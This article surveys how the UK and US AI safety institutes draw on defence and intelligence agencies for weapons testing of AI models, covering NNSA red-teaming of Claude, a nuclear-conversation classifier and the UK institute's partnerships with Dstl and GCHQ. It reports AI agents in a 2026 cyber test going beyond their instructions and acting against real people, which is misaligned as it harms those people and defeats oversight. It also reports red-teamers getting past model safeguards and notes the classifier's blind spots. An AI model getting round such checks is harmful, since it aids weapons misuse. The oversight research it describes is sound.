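# Reliance of AI safety institutes on defence and intelligence agencies for weapons expertise

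## AI safety institutes and the security agencies that help them test models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Much of its work is assessing whether a model could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a damaging cyberattack. The institutes are small civilian offices. Security agencies, meaning defence laboratories, nuclear weapons bodies and intelligence services, hold most government knowledge of such weapons, so the institutes rely on them for expertise. The first two institutes, which the United Kingdom and the United States announced within a week of each other in 2023, both work this way.

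*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, also regulates the market. The British institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), rules out labelling any system "safe" and leaves release decisions to others. An institute that cannot block a release has to rely on its findings, so it matters a good deal who believes them.

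### Founding and changes of name

The UK institute began as a government taskforce on AI models, which ministers announced in April 2023. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, told a House of Lords committee that the prime minister had announced the taskforce's permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October. The institute opened on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In the founding paper, ministers argued that only governments could run tests on national security matters, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge, and promised that the institute would draw on the defence and national security community.

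On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* tied the new name to risks with security implications, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and fraud, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier output. A year before, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had published a test of class bias in career advice, in which a model steered a teenager with affluent parents towards diplomacy 93% of the time and one with poorer parents only 13% of the time. The weapons and cyber work did continue through the renaming. The institute remains part of the science and technology department, with £66 million a year and more than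 100 technical staff.

The American body started out with a broader and more open brief. NIST (2023), the standards and measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023 and invited any organisation with relevant expertise to join a consortium around it. The work was to include guidance on watermarking AI-generated content as well as methods for testing models. In June 2025 the commerce secretary turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025)

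The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to assess adversaries' AI systems, track international competition and resist foreign regulation of American technology, tasks that had little to do with safety in the older sense.

By 12 October 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) shows. This was probably because of a presidential order of September 2026, which Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, described as telling every agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super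 Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The US centre, as this section calls it under all three of its names, receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News also reported that the White House had begun to draw the centre's staff closer to itself.

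### What a weapons-related test needs

Much of the difficulty in testing a model for weapons help is knowing what to ask. To find out whether a model would help a novice make a chemical weapon, testers need the questions an attacker would ask, especially about the steps where real attempts fail. A good academic chemist may not know which steps those are, and may fill the test with ones that any textbook covers. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that mapping how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm often takes highly sensitive information about both the routes to harm and the people who might follow them.

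Testers also need someone who knows the right answer, because a model can be fluent and wrong. For its question sets the UK institute asks experts to write a rubric, a list of what a correct answer must contain. An AI model then marks the answers against the rubric, and staff calibrate its marking against scores from human experts. Where the subject is ordinary science, specialists can write such questions in the open. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a 2026 paper on misuse testing, gives the example of

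Virologists with doctorates wrote 322 questions to test practical laboratory know-how. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the wider field's methods as still immature and often opaque. Cyber tests are easier to mark. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model either finds an item hidden in a target computer system or does not.

Evaluators must also decide where to run the test. A question typed into a company's ordinary chat service can leave a copy on the company's computers, and that copy is a leak if the question reveals which step a weapons programme found hard. The model under test is a hazard as well. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), developers frequently give the US centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model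 can do as well as how well it refuses. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified environments, meaning rooms and computer systems that the government has approved for secret material.

Red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not, takes more human effort than testing with question sets. In 2023, for example, the UK institute worked with the company Faculty AI to get past a language model's safeguards. Basic prompts immediately got the model to help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses.

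The most demanding tests measure uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research should focus on uplift, whereas current practice relies on fixed question sets and red-teaming. The UK institute found that with AI models, non-experts were almost five times more likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus than with the internet alone, as reported in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The comparison with the internet matters because a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

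Nobody can lawfully run the most direct version of such a study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers who carry out or publish weapons studies may breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Judging whether success at these tasks predicts success at making a weapon requires weapons expertise, so the testers still need the security agencies.

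Time is also short. The UK institute's staff outlined a series of increasingly intensive tests, starting with automated ones that take a few days, then one or two weeks of closer probing, then several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study. They would move to the next stage only if the earlier results were worrying or surprising. An institute that follows this plan needs its outside experts most when early results are worrying and the release date is near.

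### Secrets and who may see them

Classified information is information that law or government order restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. An intelligence report on why a terrorist group failed to make a chemical weapon would typically be classified, and would also be a very good source of questions for testing AI models. A clearance is a government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. The US Energy Department's "Q" clearance, for instance, can give access to nuclear weapons design information, but only to what the holder needs for their work.

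In the United States, nuclear weapons information has its own, stricter legal category, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. It dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. By the same logic, an AI model's correct answer about weapon design could count as Restricted Data even if its training text held no secrets. A tester without clearance could not find out whether the answer was correct, and an expert who confirmed it to them would be revealing secret information.

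These rules narrow the field of possible helpers to a few organisations.

| Agency | Place in government | What its staff know |
|---|---|---|
| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Part of the US Energy Department | The US nuclear stockpile, and how to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons |
| Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories | Research centres under the NNSA | Nuclear weapon design and engineering |
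| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) | Science organisation of the UK Ministry of Defence | Chemical and biological weapons, and defence against them |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Part of the US defence department | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity |
| GCHQ | UK intelligence agency, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre | Signals intelligence and cybersecurity |

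The NNSA runs nuclear tests of AI models itself, and Dstl works with the UK institute as a named partner.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

American expertise is spread across many departments, and the US centre gathers it mainly through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. The US AI Safety Institute announced the taskforce on 20 November 2024 and became its chair. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and from the National Institutes of Health, the only medical research body in the group. The defence department brought in the NSA and its own chief AI office, the Energy Department brought ten national laboratories, and Homeland Security brought its cybersecurity agency. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

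The U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Some of these are not weapons laboratories, and they do not send only weapons scientists. Pacific Northwest, for example, chose an applied research psychologist and the leader of its investment in generative AI (PNNL, 2024).

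Members lend the taskforce experts, equipment and money. Together they develop test methods, carry out risk assessments and hold red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Evaluators from across government may also join the US centre's own tests of company models. The centre, a civilian office, convenes the group, but since 2025 its mission has been to lead only *unclassified* evaluations of national security risks and to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence bodies on the rest. NIST did not explain in the founding announcement or the 2026 update who decides what to publish when members disagree.

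### Why other states might need convincing

The institutes have so far written mainly for their own governments, allied governments and the companies that build the models. That audience may soon be too narrow, because a model released in one country can be used in another, and anyone can download a model that its developer publishes openly. Nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have also promised not to help other states make nuclear weapons, and members of the Biological Weapons Convention have made a similar promise about biological weapons. It is unsettled how far these promises cover a private company's AI model, but a government whose companies sell models around the world can expect other governments to raise the question. If two rival states ever agreed to keep weapons help out of their models, each would want evidence that the other had done so.

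In 2023, British ministers wrote that the UK institute's evidence would lay the foundations for international governance, and that the institute would share results with other countries where it could do so safely. Sharing safely is difficult for weapons tests. The most direct way to prove to another country that a model gives no weapons help would be to show it the questions, the correct answers and the model's replies, but for the most sensitive tests that would mean handing over weapons knowledge. The institute already keeps details of its methods confidential, partly so that nobody can game the tests. A state with reason to doubt a rival's assurances about its models would therefore have to trust much of the result, even though the institute had relied on the rival's weapons scientists and intelligence officers to reach it.

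## How the US nuclear weapons agency tests AI models

A private AI developer can do less testing by itself on nuclear weapons than on any other subject. It can hire virologists to write questions about laboratory work, but it can't do the same with weapon designers because most of what they know is Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has therefore done the testing itself. Its work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the few cases with a public record, and most of that record comes from Anthropic.

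### From a top secret cloud to a list of warning signs

Anthropic has given two dates for the start of this work. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the long technical document published with the model, dates the company's formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024. An Anthropic blog post of August 2025 gives the start as April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which broke the news in November 2024, also dates the start of the red-teaming to April. The dates could both be right if the two sides made their agreement in February and started testing in April. This would also fit the March 2024 release of Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model that the NNSA tested.

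Before anyone could ask Claude classified questions, Anthropic had to put the model on computers the government had approved for classified information. It did so through its existing partnership with the cloud company Amazon Web Services. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company also had commercial reasons to make Claude available on classified systems. A week before the news of the nuclear tests, it had joined with Amazon and the defence software firm Palantir to offer Claude to American intelligence agencies.

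NNSA staff then tried to get information from Claude that could help someone make a weapon. The pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, started with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published how many people took part, how they chose their questions or what they counted as a dangerous answer. Anthropic withheld the findings but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

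To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gives Anthropic only what the company called "high-level metrics and guidance". A developer in that position might learn that its new model is more worrying than the last one, and roughly in what way, without seeing the question that exposed the problem.

After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA staff drew up a list of indicators, or signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with Anthropic's staff, so they had to leave out anything the NNSA considered too secret to share.

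Anthropic's staff used the list to make a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. They needed example conversations to check it, but neither side could supply real ones because the NNSA had to keep its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic took some example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the cycle. By August 2025, Anthropic was running the classifier on a portion of Claude's real traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

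### How the classifier did in its test

In Anthropic's preliminary test, the classifier labelled 96.2% of the conversations correctly. The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning conversations, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally reported the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the tool had wrongly flagged, and was later corrected.

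Anthropic's post does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but its percentages are enough to calculate the proportions. The classifier's only errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were concerning. A set of 300 would contain about 219 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed about 11, and about 81 harmless ones.

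The classifier's 96% accuracy was measured on 300 prompts, so chance may have affected the result. The standard error is the square root of 0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 300, or about 1.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points either way. The classifier's true accuracy on prompts of this kind and in this mix is therefore probably between 94% and 98%.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test included only about 81 harmless prompts. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would still have a 44% chance of flagging none of the 81, and one that wrongly flagged 3.6% would have a 5% chance.

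The test may also have been easier than real use. Anthropic described several rounds of testing and adjustment but did not state whether the final score came from prompts not used in earlier rounds. If it reused prompts, the score is probably too high. The artificial prompts were clear examples of one kind or the other, whereas Anthropic found actual user traffic "more complex and surprising".

### Why accuracy means little when real cases are rare

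Almost nobody who talks to an AI model wants to build a nuclear weapon, and this changes what a score such as 96% is worth. Suppose that 10 in every million conversations are concerning, that the classifier catches 95% of those, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented for illustration. A million conversations would then come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
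|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

Reviewers would have to sort through about 10,000 false flags to find 9 or 10 true ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would be right, even though the classifier would have labelled 99% of all conversations correctly. A useless classifier that never flagged anything would label 99.999% of them correctly.

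For half of the flags in this example to be right, the classifier's false alarm rate could be no higher than about one in 100,000 harmless conversations. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to run about 300,000 harmless conversations through it without a false alarm, and the reported test had only about 81. NNSA experts could hardly check the labels on hundreds of thousands of prompts, so most of the evidence has to come from real use.

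Anthropic has described some of that experience, though without numbers. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news in 2025, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, used the extra context to correctly identify them as harmless. A second check is a sensible way to handle the problem of rare cases, because the first filter can raise many false alarms if the second removes most of them with little effort.

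Anthropic also reported that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of its own red-teamers sent to Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This is encouraging, but someone who wanted a weapon would probably try harder to hide their intent. Anthropic has not published a false alarm rate for real traffic. The number of concerning conversations the classifier misses is even harder to determine, because someone with the right expertise would have to review the conversations it did not flag.

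### The 2024 order to test, and its withdrawal

The NNSA began red-teaming Claude before any president had ordered it to test AI models systematically. President Biden did so in October 2024 in a National Security Memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25. The published text (White House, 2024) gave the Energy Department 120 days to develop, mainly through the NNSA, a way to test AI models quickly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks. The department was to build facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, which could draw on Restricted Data and secret intelligence about threats. It was to write automated tests, keep them up to date, and give human red-teamers a way to question the models. It also had to work out how to move models, including companies' private models and open-weight models that anyone can download, into these facilities lawfully and safely.

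Once a frontier model had reached the NNSA at the right classification level, the department had 30 days to complete a first evaluation. Where appropriate, it was to test the model again after fine-tuning (further training on selected material) or other changes that might improve its performance. At least once a year, it had to send the president a summary of every evaluation, say whether anything needed correcting, and judge whether its test methods were adequate.

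The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) presented the NNSA as leading this work for the whole government. The US AI Safety Institute had a supporting role. Biden told the institute to test, before release, whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, among other risks, but he did not name nuclear weapons. Other agencies had to send the institute their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. If an agency found that a model could do serious harm, it would tell the developer mainly through the institute. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), the Energy and Commerce departments had agreed earlier that year to work together on testing.

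Plans for AI tests related to chemical and biological weapons were much less advanced. The president asked for a roadmap for classified tests in these areas and a pilot project to provide the facilities. The civilian institute therefore depended most completely on a security agency for tests related to nuclear weapons.

All the deadlines for the nuclear work fell after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. The NNSA's new testing capability was due in February, the first evaluations in April and the first report to the president in July. In June 2026, Trump cancelled the entire memorandum, NSM-25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced it and its associated guidance, and the public text contains no order to test AI models for help with nuclear weapons. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026),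 officials complained that NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and had left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint concerns the nuclear tests of AI models, and the order for them may have been dropped only because the rest of the memorandum was.

Some parts of the new memorandum resemble the old order. Trump told the Energy Department, the NSA and others to form partnerships with willing companies, but the purpose is to protect American AI technology from theft and copying. The partnerships may include joint red-teaming. He also asked the heads of the NSA and the intelligence community for standard ways of testing AI for national security, though the document is mostly about the AI systems the government itself uses. A classified annex was due within 90 days, by the end of September 2026 at the latest. It could contain an order to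 test AI models for nuclear risks without the public knowing.

The testing may well have continued, since the NNSA began it without a presidential order and could carry on without one. But no public order now requires the agency to test a new frontier model within 30 days, or to tell the president how good its tests are.

### Other developers, and what the public learns

It is much less clear how much testing the NNSA has done on models from companies other than Anthropic. OpenAI, like Anthropic, signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 to have its models tested for national security risks before release. The US centre's 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI make testing for nuclear risks possible, but they do not show that the NNSA has tested those companies' models. Los Alamos announced in July 2024 that it would work with OpenAI to evaluate how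 AI models could help people in a laboratory, but that work was about biology.

Other companies could adopt the classifier more easily than the tests. Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily use the tool. But they don't have to, and a classifier that monitors only Claude can't detect someone asking another model the same questions.

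The public learns very little about the results. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stated that it runs no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results. The card covers this subject in one paragraph and biology in about a dozen pages. The biology section includes, for example, a trial in which experts had to plan how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Those with Claude's help scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, but their plans still contained an average of 5.8 critical errors. Readers can use such figures to dispute Anthropic's conclusions on biology, but on nuclear weapons they are told only that tests take place.

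To decide which safeguards a model needs, Anthropic asks whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, it relies on an agency whose evidence it cannot inspect because of secrecy. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty in biology. It wrote that, partly because of restrictions on information, it had only a limited understanding of which state programmes might misuse a model and what they would need from it.

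Later documents leave some doubt about whether the nuclear tests have continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May, said that the company's own policy required testing for all four kinds of weapon before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, still had a heading for radiological and nuclear risks. But the summary of tests under the same policy in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, listed chemical and biological weapons and did not mention nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that anything had stopped, because summaries leave things out and the NNSA had always done the nuclear tests itself. The federal ban on Anthropic in 2026 is another reason for doubt.

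### Does it prove anything to test a model that has seen no secrets?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, doubts that these tests can show much. In remarks that Wired reported in 2025, Khlaaf argued that probing a model proves little if the model was never trained on sensitive nuclear data. When such a model fails to help with a weapon, the likely reason is that it lacks the data, so the failure does not show that the testers asked the right questions. A classifier based on those tests has the same weakness.

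The objection is part of a wider criticism. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) called the focus on AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hypothetical and narrow. It argued that this focus had crowded out discussion of how armed forces already use AI, for instance in surveillance and finding targets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) pointed out that Cold War analysts of nuclear systems established levels of acceptable risk that engineers still work to, while governments have yet to agree on any for AI. The NNSA's tests are open to the same complaint, since neither the agency nor Anthropic has published how much nuclear help from a model would be too much.

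Khlaaf is probably right about the training data. Anthropic says it trains on public web pages, non-public data from other companies, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who agreed to share them, and data it generated itself. Nothing in that description suggests that the data includes government secrets, and anyone who gave Anthropic Restricted Data for ordinary training would probably be committing a crime.

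The tests may still have been useful, because the person the NNSA is worried about would be using the same model, with the same gaps in its training. If Claude doesn't know enough to help the testers, it can't help that person either. But this applies only to the model as released. An attacker might supply their own documents, or fine-tune an open-weight model on them, and finding no danger in the original model would then be little reassurance.

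A model can also work out a secret without having been trained on one, much as the journalist in the *Progressive* case did. In NSM-25 the White House warned that AI systems had already extracted "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data, and told agencies to consider this when deciding what to declassify. Only cleared experts could recognise such an answer as correct, which is a good reason to have NNSA staff ask the questions. The reason is stronger for the models of 2026 than for Claude 3 Sonnet, which was much worse at reasoning. It shows that the tests could find some secrets, but not that they would find all those a model could reveal.

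The objection applies less to the classifier than to the red-teaming. The classifier checks for signs of a user's intent, and NNSA experts can recognise a worrying question whether or not the model can answer it. But the NNSA based the classifier's indicators partly on what it learned from red-teaming. If the early models were too weak to help with some route to a weapon, the testers may have had little reason to explore that route, and the classifier may lack indicators for it.

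VCDNP (2025), a non-proliferation centre in Vienna, argues that developers can do a great deal to keep AI models from helping someone build a nuclear weapon by concentrating on the security of nuclear materials, without discussing the technical details of the device. If so, the classifier could still catch many of the conversations that matter most using a list of indicators that leaves out the secrets. But people outside the weapons agencies could then perhaps have written a good part of the list, which would weaken the case for secrecy.

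The NNSA could meet Khlaaf's objection more directly with a control. Inside a secure facility, it could fine-tune a copy of a model on secret weapons material and check whether its test questions drew out that knowledge. If they did not, the questions would be at fault, and a clean result for an ordinary model would mean little. Biden's memorandum ordered fine-tuning tests that would have been a step in this direction, but Trump has withdrawn the order, and the NNSA has not said whether it ran any of them.

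Khlaaf's objection is strongest against broad conclusions, such as that the NNSA's questions covered every route to a weapon, or that a good result for one model is good evidence about its successors. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a particular model, as released, gave weapons experts nothing they thought dangerous. Public evidence does not establish even that claim, because Anthropic has not published the results.

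## How the UK institute works with defence scientists and intelligence agencies

In the American nuclear tests, a company worked directly with the weapons agency, and the civilian institute had little involvement. The UK institute acts as an intermediary between developers and the security agencies. Developers give it their models, and it gets the knowledge it lacks from the agencies through partnerships, joint projects and the people it hires. The public record is fairly good on cyberattacks and staffing but very limited on chemical and biological weapons, where the institute probably needs the most help.

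### The partnership with Dstl

Ministers announced the institute's partnership with Dstl, the defence ministry's science organisation, in February 2025, on the same day they renamed the institute. The UK government described the partnership in one sentence, writing that the institute would work with bodies across government, including Dstl, "to assess the risks posed by frontier AI". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament much the same in *AI Security Institute* and added that Britain would share the institute's research with its allies.

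Ministers did not give a budget, staff numbers or a list of tasks for the partnership in either text. They also did not explain whether Dstl may see a model before its release or object to a finding. It is unclear how much of the partnership was new. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke that day of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", so some of it must have existed already.

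Dstl's chemical and biological laboratories are at Porton Down in Wiltshire, where its scientists identified the nerve agent in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The scientists study dangerous agents to detect them, protect people from them and treat victims, which gives them practical knowledge that few academics have.

The government has not described what these scientists do for the institute. They could plausibly help to choose the test questions, mark the answers and judge how well a harmless stand-in task represents the dangerous one. Some tests may also need experiments. In a 2026 job advert, the institute mentioned "external wet-lab collaborations", meaning work with real materials in outside laboratories, but did not name them.

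Neither announcement mentioned nuclear weapons. Britain's nuclear weapon designers work for a separate body, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which ministers did not list among the institute's partners. The institute may have a private arrangement with it, but there is no public record of British tests like the NNSA's tests of Claude.

In October 2026 the government set up the AI Biosecurity Lab, a non-profit organisation that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes it as part of a wider national initiative that also includes Dstl and the public health and animal health agencies. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them, largely in computing credits and access to their models. The lab has no stated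 part in testing models for weapons help, but Dstl now belongs to an initiative that depends partly on gifts from two companies whose models the institute tests.

### GCHQ and its cyber security centre

The institute's main partner on cyberattacks is GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on protecting their computers. Much of NCSC's job is to warn the public, so its work with the institute is easier to follow than Dstl's.

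Some of that work concerns the safety of the tests themselves. In August 2026 the institute reported that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions during a cyber test and taken sustained action against real people. Staff had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that several of its teams made with NCSC's support. They restricted internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how the tests were designed. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing.

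NCSC's help here was practical and hard to object to, but an agency that advises on how to run a dangerous test safely will have some influence on which tests go ahead. NCSC and the institute are also working out how the government should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

In February 2025, ministers listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) among the bodies the institute would work with. GCHQ is a named partner in LASR. The University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* lists the other partners as NCSC, the Foreign Office, the science department, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast, Oxford and the company Plexal. The government initially gave LASR £8.22 million, about an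 eighth of the institute's annual funding, and hoped industry would add more.

LASR's researchers study how to keep AI systems secure and how to make the country more resilient to cyberattacks, work that has little to do with weapons. Oxford's part began with ten doctoral students and a project on risks in the AI supply chain. LASR is probably most useful to the institute as a place where university researchers and GCHQ staff work on the same problems, some of which they can discuss openly.

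### Staff and clearances

The institute also brings in expertise through hiring. In May 2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, a former top AI officer at GCHQ. By November it had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, described staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, including weapons inspectors and code breakers. It did not report how many came from the agencies.

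In *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advert that closed in September 2026, AISI sought someone for its chemical and biological team to study AI models that specialise in biology, such as those that design proteins. It counted experience at Dstl or the defence ministry as an advantage, equal to experience in public health, universities, biotechnology or AI companies, but required none of these. The team already included virologists, bacteriologists, software engineers and behavioural scientists. This suggests the institute is hiring scientists who can work with Dstl, rather than simply transferring Dstl's own.

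Clearance, however, was compulsory. The successful candidate had to pass Security Check, which normally requires five years' residence in the UK, and then Developed Vetting, which typically requires about ten. Developed Vetting is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to top secret material. The institute's standard terms require only a basic check, and higher levels are required only for particular posts. Its application form also asks whether the candidate is a citizen of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, although the institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

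A team with Developed Vetting can work with secret material, which Anthropic's staff could not do in the NNSA's tests. A scientist at the institute with this clearance could, in principle, read an intelligence report on a failed weapons programme, write test questions from it and understand why an answer was dangerous. The institute would then depend less on Dstl's judgement. However, requiring the clearance reduces the number of candidates. A leading virologist who moved to London three years ago would probably have to wait years for the post.

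In the same advert, the institute said the team would work with the security services more deeply than ever before over the next twelve months. It also mentioned secondments, in which an employer temporarily lends a member of staff, but did not name the organisations that lend people. Which organisations they are matters for the institute's independence from the security agencies, because a scientist on loan from Dstl would expect to return there.

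### Who the institute answers to

The institute developed within a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the prime minister broke up in July 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed it under the science department, but the Cabinet Office was already publishing the institute's news.

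The Cabinet Office is a civilian department too, so the move did not put the institute under defence or intelligence chiefs. It did bring the institute closer to the prime minister and to the officials who coordinate national security policy, many of whom have long worked in the Cabinet Office. On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, and the Prime Minister's Office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This warning was useful to Burnham, who was calling for international action that same day.

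Kanishka Narayan, the minister in charge of AI policy, attends Cabinet and answers to Parliament. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan in September 2026 (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked about an incident at OpenAI, the adequacy of companies' voluntary promises and a possible conflict of interest at a research funding agency, but not about the institute's ties to Dstl or GCHQ.

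The government funds the institute. The New York Times put the total at £360 million, which would last about five and a half years at the current rate of spending. Ministers have not said whether any of this money pays for Dstl's time.

### How results reach the public, or don't

The institute publishes some of its results, shares others only with the developer and keeps others within government. The Star reported that it keeps much of its research private, sharing it with certain agencies and companies. The institute has not published a rule for deciding which results go where, or named the person who decides, so its practice has to be inferred from individual cases.

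When the UK institute's staff find a way around a model's safeguards, they tell the developer so that it can fix the fault. In spring 2026, they took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The public learned how long this took but not what method the staff used.

The AI Security Institute is quicker to publish measurements of what a model can do in a cyberattack. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety tests, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. It also disclosed the August incident, which was an embarrassment. The institute has published other cyber tests only in part. In a later report on trends, it compared new results with "internal evaluations" from 2025, in which open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones.

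### A published result: the Zero Energy network

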